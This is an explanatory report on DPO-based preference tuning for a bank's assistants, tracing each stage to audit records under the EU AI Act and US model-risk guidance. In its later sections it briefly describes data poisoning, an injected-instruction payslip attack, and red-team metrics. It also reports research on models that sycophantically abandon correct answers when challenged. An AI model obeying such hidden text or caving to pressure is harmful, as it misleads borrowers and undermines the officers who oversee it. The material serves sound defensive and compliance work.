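# Preference-Based Alignment Pipelines for Regulated Enterprise AI: From Preference Data to Audit Records

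## The stages of a preference-based alignment pipeline

Preference-based alignment uses comparisons between answers to change how a language model behaves. People, or another model standing in for them, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the marked one more likely. The method suits requirements that a reviewer can recognise in an answer but could not easily write down as a test, such as whether a reply to an anxious borrower is honest without being brutal. Banks, law firms and hospitals have many such requirements. They also have to expect that an internal auditor or a regulator will later ask how the model came to behave as it does, so their pipelines must produce records about the tuned model as well as the model itself.

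Preference-based alignment began as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the classic recipe. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences, and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. ChatGPT was trained this way, but the process was awkward to run. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), that trains the language model on the preferences with a single loss function, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the paper's summarisation test, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO,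 the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. The paper's models had at most 6 billion parameters, and later comparisons have tended to favour PPO. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with ties for the rest.

In 2026, DPO is mostly a low-compute step after supervised fine-tuning. It is common in training recipes for open-weight models (models that anyone can download and change). Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, says it can produce a solid model but not the best one. The leading laboratories rely more on reinforcement learning, and developers often skip preference tuning when a program can check the answer, according to the handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026).

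### From a written policy to preference pairs

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts, cards and mortgages. It starts from an open-weight model and a policy that its compliance staff have written. One rule forbids the assistant from predicting the outcome of a credit application. Another requires it to mention the bank's hardship team to anyone who is struggling to pay. The policy-writing stage turns laws, internal rules and past complaints into a numbered list of rules, each specific enough for a reviewer to apply to a single answer. Much of the project's difficulty is in this stage, because two reviewers told only to "treat customers fairly" have no common way of choosing between two answers.

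The bank then gathers prompts and obtains at least two answers to each. In one prompt, a customer mentions two missed card payments and asks whether a mortgage is still possible. One answer assures the customer that the missed payments will not matter. The other explains that the bank looks at the whole credit history, does not predict the result, and offers an appointment. A reviewer marks the careful answer as chosen and the reassuring one as rejected. The prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ (w for winner) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (l for loser) form one preference pair.

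Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build such data, treats the source of the candidate answers as a separate design decision. The bank can generate them with the model it is training, though this can yield poor candidates. Taking them from a stronger model or an existing collection requires less computation, but then the bank trains its model on sentences that the model would seldom have written.

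The choice of judge matters as much. A language model used as a judge (an LLM judge) is fast, but Song collects evidence that such judges favour answers from their own model family, longer answers, and whichever answer they see first. The usual remedies are to use a judge from a different family, correct for length, and show every pair in both orders. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries, two people agreed 65% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with a person. Agreement reached 87% only where one of the systems was plainly worse. The bank would do well to have two people mark a sample of the pairs and to record their disagreements, because a rule that splits trained staff evenly probably needs rewriting.

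Many pipelines also include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to imitate example answers written by experts. It minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The bank can leave SFT out if its starting model already writes acceptable replies. Otherwise SFT is hard to avoid, because preference training can strengthen only the attempts a model already makes, a limit that *What Broke & Why* describes for reinforcement learning. If every sampled answer promises a mortgage, reviewers have no good answer to mark as chosen.

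SFT normally comes before sampling answers, because the fine-tuned model generates the candidates and also serves as the reference model, the frozen copy against which DPO measures change. If the bank has taken its pairs from elsewhere and has no such model, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the chosen answers first, so that the reference model's outputs are closer to the answers in the data.

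### Turning comparisons into scores

A preference pair contains no number. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a reviewer preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

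Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Preference pairs go in, and training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. The loss is small when chosen answers outscore rejected ones by a wide gap.

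Only the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt matter, so adding the same amount to all of those scores changes nothing. A score of 3 on a mortgage question is therefore not comparable with a 3 on a card fraud question without further calibration, which is easy to overlook when setting a pass mark.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes a single consistent set of preferences, and Zeng and colleagues give a counterexample that a bank could easily reproduce. Suppose compliance ranks three answers C, A, B, customer service ranks them B, C, A, and the mortgage desk ranks them A, B, C. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three departments prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which makes a dispute between departments look like indifference. If the dataset records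 who judged each pair, somebody can at least find the dispute later.

### Deriving the DPO loss

In RLHF the reward model now scores fresh answers from the language model, and training pursues high scores within a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. The setting β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift to answers unlike anything the reviewers saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or settle on a handful of high-scoring phrases.

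Rafailov and colleagues start from this same objective and solve it on paper. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$:

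$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sum $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the bracket becomes $\log(\pi/\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The average of the first term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution.

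It is not a solution that anyone can compute directly, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the solution:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of the reviewer's choice, written with language models alone. Putting the trainable model $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

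$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Preference pairs, a reference model and a value for β go into this stage, and a tuned model comes out.

### The mortgage pair in numbers

Before training, the model and its reference are the same, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the careful answer and −1 for the reassuring one. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to give the careful answer ($e^2$), and about 0.37 times as likely to give the reassuring one ($e^{-1}$). The log-ratios differ by 3. With β = 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper, the scaled margin is 0.3, $\sigma(0.3)$ is 0.574, and the loss is about 0.554.

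That is a small drop in loss for a sevenfold rise in probability. With β = 0.5, which the 2023 paper used for summarisation, the same shift gives a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. Because a higher β makes the loss small after only a modest change, it keeps the model closer to its reference than a low β does.

If the log-ratios are −1 for the careful answer and −4 for the reassuring one, the difference is again 3 and the loss is again 0.554, but the careful answer has become less likely than it was before training. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice, with the rejected answer's falling faster. The lost probability has to go to other answers, including ones that no reviewer has judged. A training log that holds only the loss and the margin would not show this fall, so the bank should log the two probabilities separately.

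Zeng and colleagues trace a related weakness to the last step of the derivation, where the trainable model replaces $\pi^*$ and no longer has to be the solution for any reward. In their toy example, the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each and never produces C, and the only preference pair has A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one. RLHF moves all the probability to A. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as B has probability zero, even if C has a probability of 90%. Real training runs stop long before that limit, so the example shows what the loss permits rather than what usually happens. It is still a good reason to test the assistant on subjects that the preference pairs do not cover.

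### Why keep a reward model

DPO does not need a separate reward model, but many DPO pipelines include one, which can help choose the training pairs. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes two filters for safety data, both based on a risk score. The first keeps a pair only if the scores of its two answers differ by more than a set margin. The second discards a pair if the chosen answer is too risky, because the model would otherwise learn to prefer the less harmful of two harmful answers. For the bank, the second filter would discard a pair in which both answers promise the mortgage but one does so more politely. This filter needs a scorer with an absolute scale, which a plain Bradley–Terry reward model does not have.

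A reward model can also pick the best of several candidate answers for further fine-tuning, a method known as rejection sampling. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Taking the best answer per prompt keeps all five prompts, but taking the five highest scores overall would, on his figures, keep two answers to one prompt and none to another. If the omitted prompt were about payment difficulties, the bank would unintentionally drop its most sensitive subject from training.

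In the testing stage, the bank can use a reward model to score the assistant's answers to fresh prompts before and after DPO. If the bank also used that model to choose the training pairs, a higher score is weak evidence of improvement, because the test applies the same standard that shaped the data, including its blind spots.

Later reinforcement learning needs a reward model because the algorithm keeps producing new answers that have to be scored. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that does not need one, because a program can check the answer to every training prompt. A program can also check parts of the bank's work, such as whether a quoted interest rate matches the rate table, but it cannot check whether a refusal to predict a credit decision was clear and courteous.

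Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, add that a separate reward model reduces the effect of mislabelled pairs and handles unfamiliar prompts better, while DPO tends to overfit its training pairs. However, classic RLHF holds four models in memory, compared with two for DPO. They recommend DPO for well-defined tasks with clear preferences. Some of the bank's rules fit that description better than others.

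### Red teaming, release and records

In red teaming, testers try to make the tuned model break its rules before release. They run a set of attack prompts and list the failures, some of which may become new preference pairs. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a forbidden answer. If 12 of 400 attempts get the model to promise credit, the rate is 3%. This rate applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried, and a small sample can miss rare failures. Even if none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, a true rate of nearly 1% is still plausible. Testers also need to ask ordinary questions to check whether the model has begun to refuse them.

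A named person or committee makes the release decision after comparing the test results with limits the bank set beforehand. They may approve release, approve it for some subjects only, or require a return to an earlier stage. Each stage produces an audit artefact, a record that a third party can check.

| Stage | Basic audit artefact |
|---|---|
| Written policy | Dated version of the rules, with the name of the approver |
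| Preference collection | Dataset record: who or what wrote and judged each answer, and under which rule |
| SFT, if used | Training log, with file fingerprints (hashes) of the data and the model |
| Reward model, if used | Report of its accuracy on pairs kept out of training |
| DPO | Settings, including β and the reference model, and a log of both answers' probabilities |
| Red teaming | Test report with every prompt, answer and verdict |
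| Release decision | Signed decision with limits, results and reasons |
| Record-keeping | Index that ties all of these to one model version |

People use such a file to support three claims: that the bank followed its process, that the assistant behaves as required, and that the bank complies with the law. The artefacts best support the first claim, because an auditor can confirm that the approved policy predates the preference pairs, that the dataset's hash matches the one in the training log, and that the model in service is the one the committee approved.

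A model's behaviour needs to be tested after training, and there is now good experimental evidence that reading the training data cannot replace those tests. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The study took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested had answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 different ways. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the share of abandoned answers rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Yet only 11 of the preference pairs, 0.004% of the total, involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not wrongly give way in any of them.

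The cause was which models had written the answers. For nearly half of the pairs, a large model had written every chosen answer and a small one every rejected answer, and the large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference. The effect was much weaker when the answers came from a varied pool of models and GPT-4.1 did the judging, so the risk comes from certain ways of making pairs rather than from DPO itself. With the same fault, the bank's assistant would quote the right overdraft fee and then retract its answer because the customer insisted on a lower one. An auditor who read every pair would have found nothing wrong, but a dataset record that named the models behind the answers, together with a test of those models, would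 have given some warning. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio of their rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the result.

Training logs and test reports don't settle whether the bank complies with the law. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) proposes a standard way to describe any change to a trained model: what changed, why, with what data, for how long, how much of the model it affected, and what type of model it was. The bank's DPO run could be described this way. But according to the paper, whether a change requires a new certification or filing must be determined separately, based on the system's intended purpose, its risks, its effects in operation and the applicable legal route. The same DPO run could therefore have different legal consequences in an assistant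 that explains card fees and in one that helps decide who gets a loan, even if the two technical files were identical.

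## What the EU AI Act requires of each stage

Suppose the bank builds a second assistant, for its loan officers. It summarises the income, debts and payment history in an applicant's file, then assesses whether the applicant can repay and gives its reasons. The bank makes it the same way as the first, by tuning an open-weight model with DPO on pairs that its credit staff have judged. The legal position is very different, because the EU AI Act sets strict controls for a list of high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. An assistant that only explains card fees is outside the list, although the bank must still tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

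The model may count as high-risk even if its role is minor. The Commission missed a February deadline for guidelines on classification and released a draft on 19 May 2026, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the draft covers systems in which several components jointly influence a decision. If the language model writes the summary and an older scorecard produces the score, the bank has such a system and would be prudent to treat all of it as high-risk.

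### Who counts as the provider

Most of the duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, defines a provider as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes using it in-house, so the bank is the provider of its credit assistant even though it doesn't sell the assistant and somebody else trained the underlying model. The bank is also the deployer because its own staff use the system.

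According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that starts from another company's finished system becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. For example, a lender that starts using a general office assistant to assess loan applications would become a provider even without training a model.

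DPO on a bought-in credit product is harder to classify. A change is a substantial modification only if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the pre-release check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If the vendor planned for customers to tune the product on their own preference pairs, the lender may remain a deployer. If not, the lender has to judge for itself whether the tuning affects compliance. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this, according to the think tank CERRE's report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

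A 2026 amendment specifies what the original provider must give a company that takes over its role: adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A lender should check for such a clause before paying anyone to judge answers.

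The bank in the main example has no such predecessor, but it does have a supplier, the developer of the open-weight model. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the bank needs. This rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. However, Article 53 exempts most developers of open-source models from preparing documentation for companies that build on their models. A bank that downloads a model from a public site may be entitled to an agreement but have nobody to sign it with. Some developers publish more than they have to, as the Swiss makers of Apertus did with their EU documents, and a regulated company has good reason to prefer their models.

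### The threshold of one third

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. It does not specify when tuning such a model makes a company the provider of a new one. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

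For a large language model of the usual kind, the guidelines estimate the number of operations as

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

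operations. One third of that is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$.

Running DPO on 100,000 pairs, with two answers of 1,000 tokens per pair, means processing $2 \times 10^8$ tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one training pass takes $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^8) = 8.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The reference model also processes every answer, but because it isn't trained, it needs only about two operations per parameter and token instead of six. That adds $2.8 \times 10^{19}$, for a total of roughly $1.1 \times 10^{20}$. The guidelines do not mention DPO's reference model, so including it is the cautious choice.

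The total is almost 19,000 times smaller than the threshold. Longer prompts would increase it, but even if each answer followed a 4,000-token credit file, the total would be five times higher and still thousands of times too small. With short prompts, the bank would need nearly 1.9 billion pairs to exceed the threshold.

The guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models, run evaluations and do red teaming. Generating candidate answers, including those later discarded, can count if the original model has systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, which the model in this example does not reach.

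If a company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a model without systemic risk becomes a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The bank's DPO run is still about 300 times smaller.

The threshold still applies. The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offers the version of 18 July 2025, and the Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the threshold. The FAQ adds that tuning makes a company a model provider only "in exceptional circumstances". Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and new data. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and may revise the threshold as tuning budgets grow.

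Compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. The preference training that Blank and colleagues studied made a model abandon correct answers far more readily, using a tiny fraction of the compute of the original training. This matters less for the bank than it might, because the duties for high-risk systems have no compute threshold. After a very small DPO run, the bank is still fully subject to the rules for system providers, though not to those for model providers.

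### Written rules and preference pairs

Article 9 requires a documented risk management system that runs for as long as the assistant is in use. The bank has to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. One risk is that the assistant treats a career break for childcare as a sign of unreliability. The bank also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a hurried loan officer copying the assistant's assessment into the decision without opening the file.

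Preference training can address the career break risk. The bank writes a rule against inferring unreliability from family leave, and reviewers reject answers that break it. The risk from the hurried officer requires a change to the working procedure, because preference training cannot make an officer open a file. The Act requires the bank to document this reasoning but prescribes no format. A simple, useful format is a table that links every risk to a rule or procedure, and every rule to the preference pairs and tests that cover it. Banks already have risk procedures under other EU laws, and Article 9 allows them to combine those procedures with the risk management it requires.

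Article 10 governs data. The article doesn't mention preference data, but its categories cover it well. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which includes preference pairs. Validation data is used to tune other settings, so it includes the pairs the bank uses to compare values of β. Testing data must allow an independent evaluation before release. If the bank turns red-team failures into new preference pairs, those prompts become training data, and the bank needs fresh prompts for the final test.

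For all three kinds of data, the European Commission's *Article 10* lists practices that the bank has to cover, including annotation and labelling, the origin of the data, checks for bias, and known gaps. A sensible reading of origin includes which model wrote each candidate answer, a detail that would be missing from a file containing only prompts and verdicts.

The bank must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. This is hard for preference pairs, because a credit officer may prefer an assessment for its confident tone, or because they agree with its conclusion, rather than for its accuracy. The bank can test whether preferred assessments are more accurate by having officers judge some pairs for which it already knows whether the borrower repaid.

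Article 10 requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The last condition is hard to apply to preferences: a wrong interest rate in a chosen answer is an error, but a pair on which two competent officers disagree may not be. The article doesn't set an acceptable level of disagreement or a number of reviewers, so the bank has to choose both and give its reasons.

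Representativeness is easier to check. If self-employed people make up 20% of applicants but only 2% of the pairs, the bank has to explain how it will address the gap. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet the rule on local context if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where it will be used. Files from the bank's own branches could support that presumption, subject to data-protection law.

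The hardest data to account for are the 15 trillion tokens used to train the open-weight model, which the bank never had. They also shaped the assistant, and Article 10 doesn't expressly limit its requirements to data that the provider collected. The bank can describe its own 100,000 pairs in detail, but for the model's training data it depends on what the developer has published. Testing the finished assistant for bias is the best substitute available, though it can't reveal where a bias came from.

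### The technical file and the tests

Article 11 names a specific artefact, the technical documentation. The bank must complete it before the assistant goes into service and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, and several items match the pipeline closely. The bank has to describe:

- any pre-trained model it used and how it changed that model
- the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise
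- the training data, including their provenance and the labelling procedure
- the tests and their metrics, with dated and signed reports
- the human oversight measures and the risk management system
- changes made over the system's lifetime

Annex IV does not mention DPO, so the bank must decide how much technical detail these headings need. "What the system is meant to optimise" should at least cover the DPO loss, the value of β and the exact reference model, because nobody could repeat the run without them. The log of both answers' probabilities is also worth including, though nothing in the Act specifically requires it.

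Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no numeric thresholds. The bank chooses the metrics and declares the results in the instructions for use. For a credit assistant, accuracy has at least two meanings. A summary is accurate if it matches the file, and a repayment prediction is accurate if it matches what borrowers later do. DPO logs often include the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher implicit reward, but this measures neither kind of accuracy.

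The article also lists attacks that providers should guard against where appropriate, and these affect more than the red-teaming stage. Data poisoning means tampering with training data. For example, a dishonest contractor could mark lenient assessments as chosen whenever a file mentions a certain employer. Model poisoning means tampering with pre-trained components, such as the downloaded model. A matching hash proves that the bank received the file the developer published, but that file could already have been poisoned. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as a payslip with hidden text telling the assistant to call the applicant reliable.

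These requirements don't include red teaming or the attack success rate. But under Article 9, the bank must test before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand, and an attack success rate fits that wording well. For example, the bank might require 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of payslip attacks succeed. The date on the threshold matters as much as the number, because a threshold that the bank set after seeing the results proves very little.

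### Oversight and logs in daily use

Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the assistant be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. The instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, but the bank largely decides how to design them.

If reviewers favour smooth, confident assessments, preference training will produce an assistant that encourages over-reliance. The bank could instead have reviewers favour answers that cite the page behind each figure and point out what is missing from the file. Sycophancy is a more direct threat to oversight. A loan officer who doubts a debt figure will challenge it, and if the assistant abandons correct figures when challenged, the officer's checking introduces errors. The bank should include such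 challenges in its tests.

Article 12 requires automatic logs of events while the system operates, to help people detect risks, monitor the assistant and notice substantial modifications. A record of the DPO training run does not satisfy this requirement. The Act sets minimum contents for the logs of certain biometric systems but not for credit systems. A sensible log entry for a credit system would include the model version, the input, the output, and whether the loan officer followed or overrode the advice.

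Article 19 requires the bank to keep these logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks store them with the documentation they keep under financial services law. A borrower may default or complain of discrimination years after the decision, so the bank has its own reasons to keep the logs longer where data-protection law allows.

### Release and the next round of training

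Under Article 43, the bank, as the credit assistant's provider, carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outside body has to examine the system before release. The bank then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system. As the deployer of a credit system, it must also assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first use and notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

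Self-assessment makes the records more important because their first sceptical reader may be an official who asks, years later, for proof that the assistant complied. For banks, that official will usually work for a national authority. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that financial institutions stay under national supervision even in cases that would otherwise go to the AI Office.

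Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures covering everything from data labelling to staff responsibilities. Banks satisfy most of the article by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, but they must set up risk management, monitoring after release, and serious incident reporting as the AI Act prescribes.

Article 18 sets a retention period of 10 years for the technical documentation, the quality management records and the declaration of conformity. It does not list the preference pairs or the model's parameters. A bank could therefore delete its data, keep a file that describes the data and gives their hash, and still have every document on the list. But a hash is useful only to somebody who has the original file to compare it with, so a bank that wants an auditor to be able to check the pairs in 2035 has to keep the pairs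 too.

The bank will probably want to run DPO again as its loan officers report bad answers. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the bank uses the system. Changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so the bank should specify there who may judge the pairs in future rounds, how far β may vary, and which tests each new version must pass. A monthly round within those limits could reasonably be defended as a planned change. Replacing the base model or using the assistant to set interest rates would be much harder to defend as one.

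| Stage | Main articles | Artefact that the Act names | Left to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 9, 17 | Documented risk management system; written procedures | How a risk becomes a rule for reviewers |
| Preference collection | 10, 15 | Account of the data and labelling, in the technical documentation | Number of reviewers; acceptable disagreement |
| SFT, reward model and DPO | 11, 15 | Technical documentation | Contents of the training log |
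| Red teaming | 9, 15 | Dated and signed test reports | Types of attack; pass mark |
| Release decision | 13, 27, 43 | Instructions for use; rights assessment; declaration of conformity | Who decides, and on what evidence |
| Use and record-keeping | 12, 14, 18, 19 | Automatic logs; 10-year file | Fields in the log; whether to keep the pairs |

The Act is fairly precise about which documents must exist but sets few requirements for the quality of their contents. Legislators left much of that to technical standards.

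### The dates and the missing standards

The bank still has almost a year before the duties for high-risk uses begin. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

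These dates come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the Annex III duties by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent summary. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards and guidance were available. CERRE explains that Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, so the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready.

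A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A standard could define adequate robustness testing. The standards bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. The European Parliament timeline lists one finished standard, on quality management, published in October 2026. The rest were still in development.

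That standard is of limited use to the bank because financial services law already covers most of its quality management duties. The bank has a greater need for standards on data and robustness. It can complete its self-assessment without them, but it then has to justify its own methods. Online compliance checkers can't replace these standards. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 checkers and found them suitable only for early orientation.

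In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mainly gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description of the changes is largely right for the bank's pipeline, because the requirements for risk management, logs, oversight and robustness are much the same as before. The new duties to help a company that takes over as provider are a real change, but they do not apply to a bank that builds its own system on a downloaded model.

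The argument for delay is that the standards are not yet available. Without them, every provider would have had to work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data meant, and national authorities could have disagreed with the answers. The European Commission also cited problems that companies and others raised in consultations throughout 2025. This is a good argument for postponing the duties, but it does not address Raposo's complaint about their substance. It also depends on the standards arriving in time for companies to use them, which is doubtful after two missed deadlines.

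The extra time helps less with preference data than with most other parts of the work. The bank can write a risk table or a set of instructions in late 2027, but if it collects preference pairs in 2026 without recording who judged them, which model wrote each answer and which rule applied, it probably won't be able to reconstruct those facts later. The assistant it releases may still depend on those pairs.

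## How US rules treat tuned models in banks and medical devices

Suppose the bank also wants to use its loan officers' assistant in the United States, where it owns a national bank with $50 billion in assets. The US has no general AI statute like the EU's. Bank examiners use general guidance on models, but regulators excluded the kind of model the bank has tuned when they rewrote that guidance in April 2026. Makers of medical devices have a more definite route, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a plan for future updates together with the device.

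### The model risk guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the main federal bank supervisors, issued joint guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve published it as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and bankers call it SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a column in American Banker, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on risk models that produced confident but wrong results and that too few people had challenged.

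Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The controls a model needs depend on its materiality, meaning how much the business relies on it and for what purpose. A scorecard used to decide billions of dollars in mortgage applications needs far more scrutiny than one used to choose who receives a newsletter.

Model development starts with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data, methods and tests. The tests may use data from outside the development sample or from a different period. For example, a bank could build a scorecard on loans made from 2018 to 2022 and test it on loans made in 2023.

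Banks normally validate a model before first using it. Validators review the design, assumptions and choice of data, then compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, such as which borrowers defaulted. A bank with an urgent need can start using a model earlier if it limits the use or watches the results more closely. Banks continue to monitor models in use because customers and markets change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" throughout, from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed.

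The same principles apply to vendor models, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The bank should still understand the model's design and development data, and monitor its results. If it customises the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. The guidance does not cover downloaded models that a bank tunes with DPO, but the same steps would suit them well.

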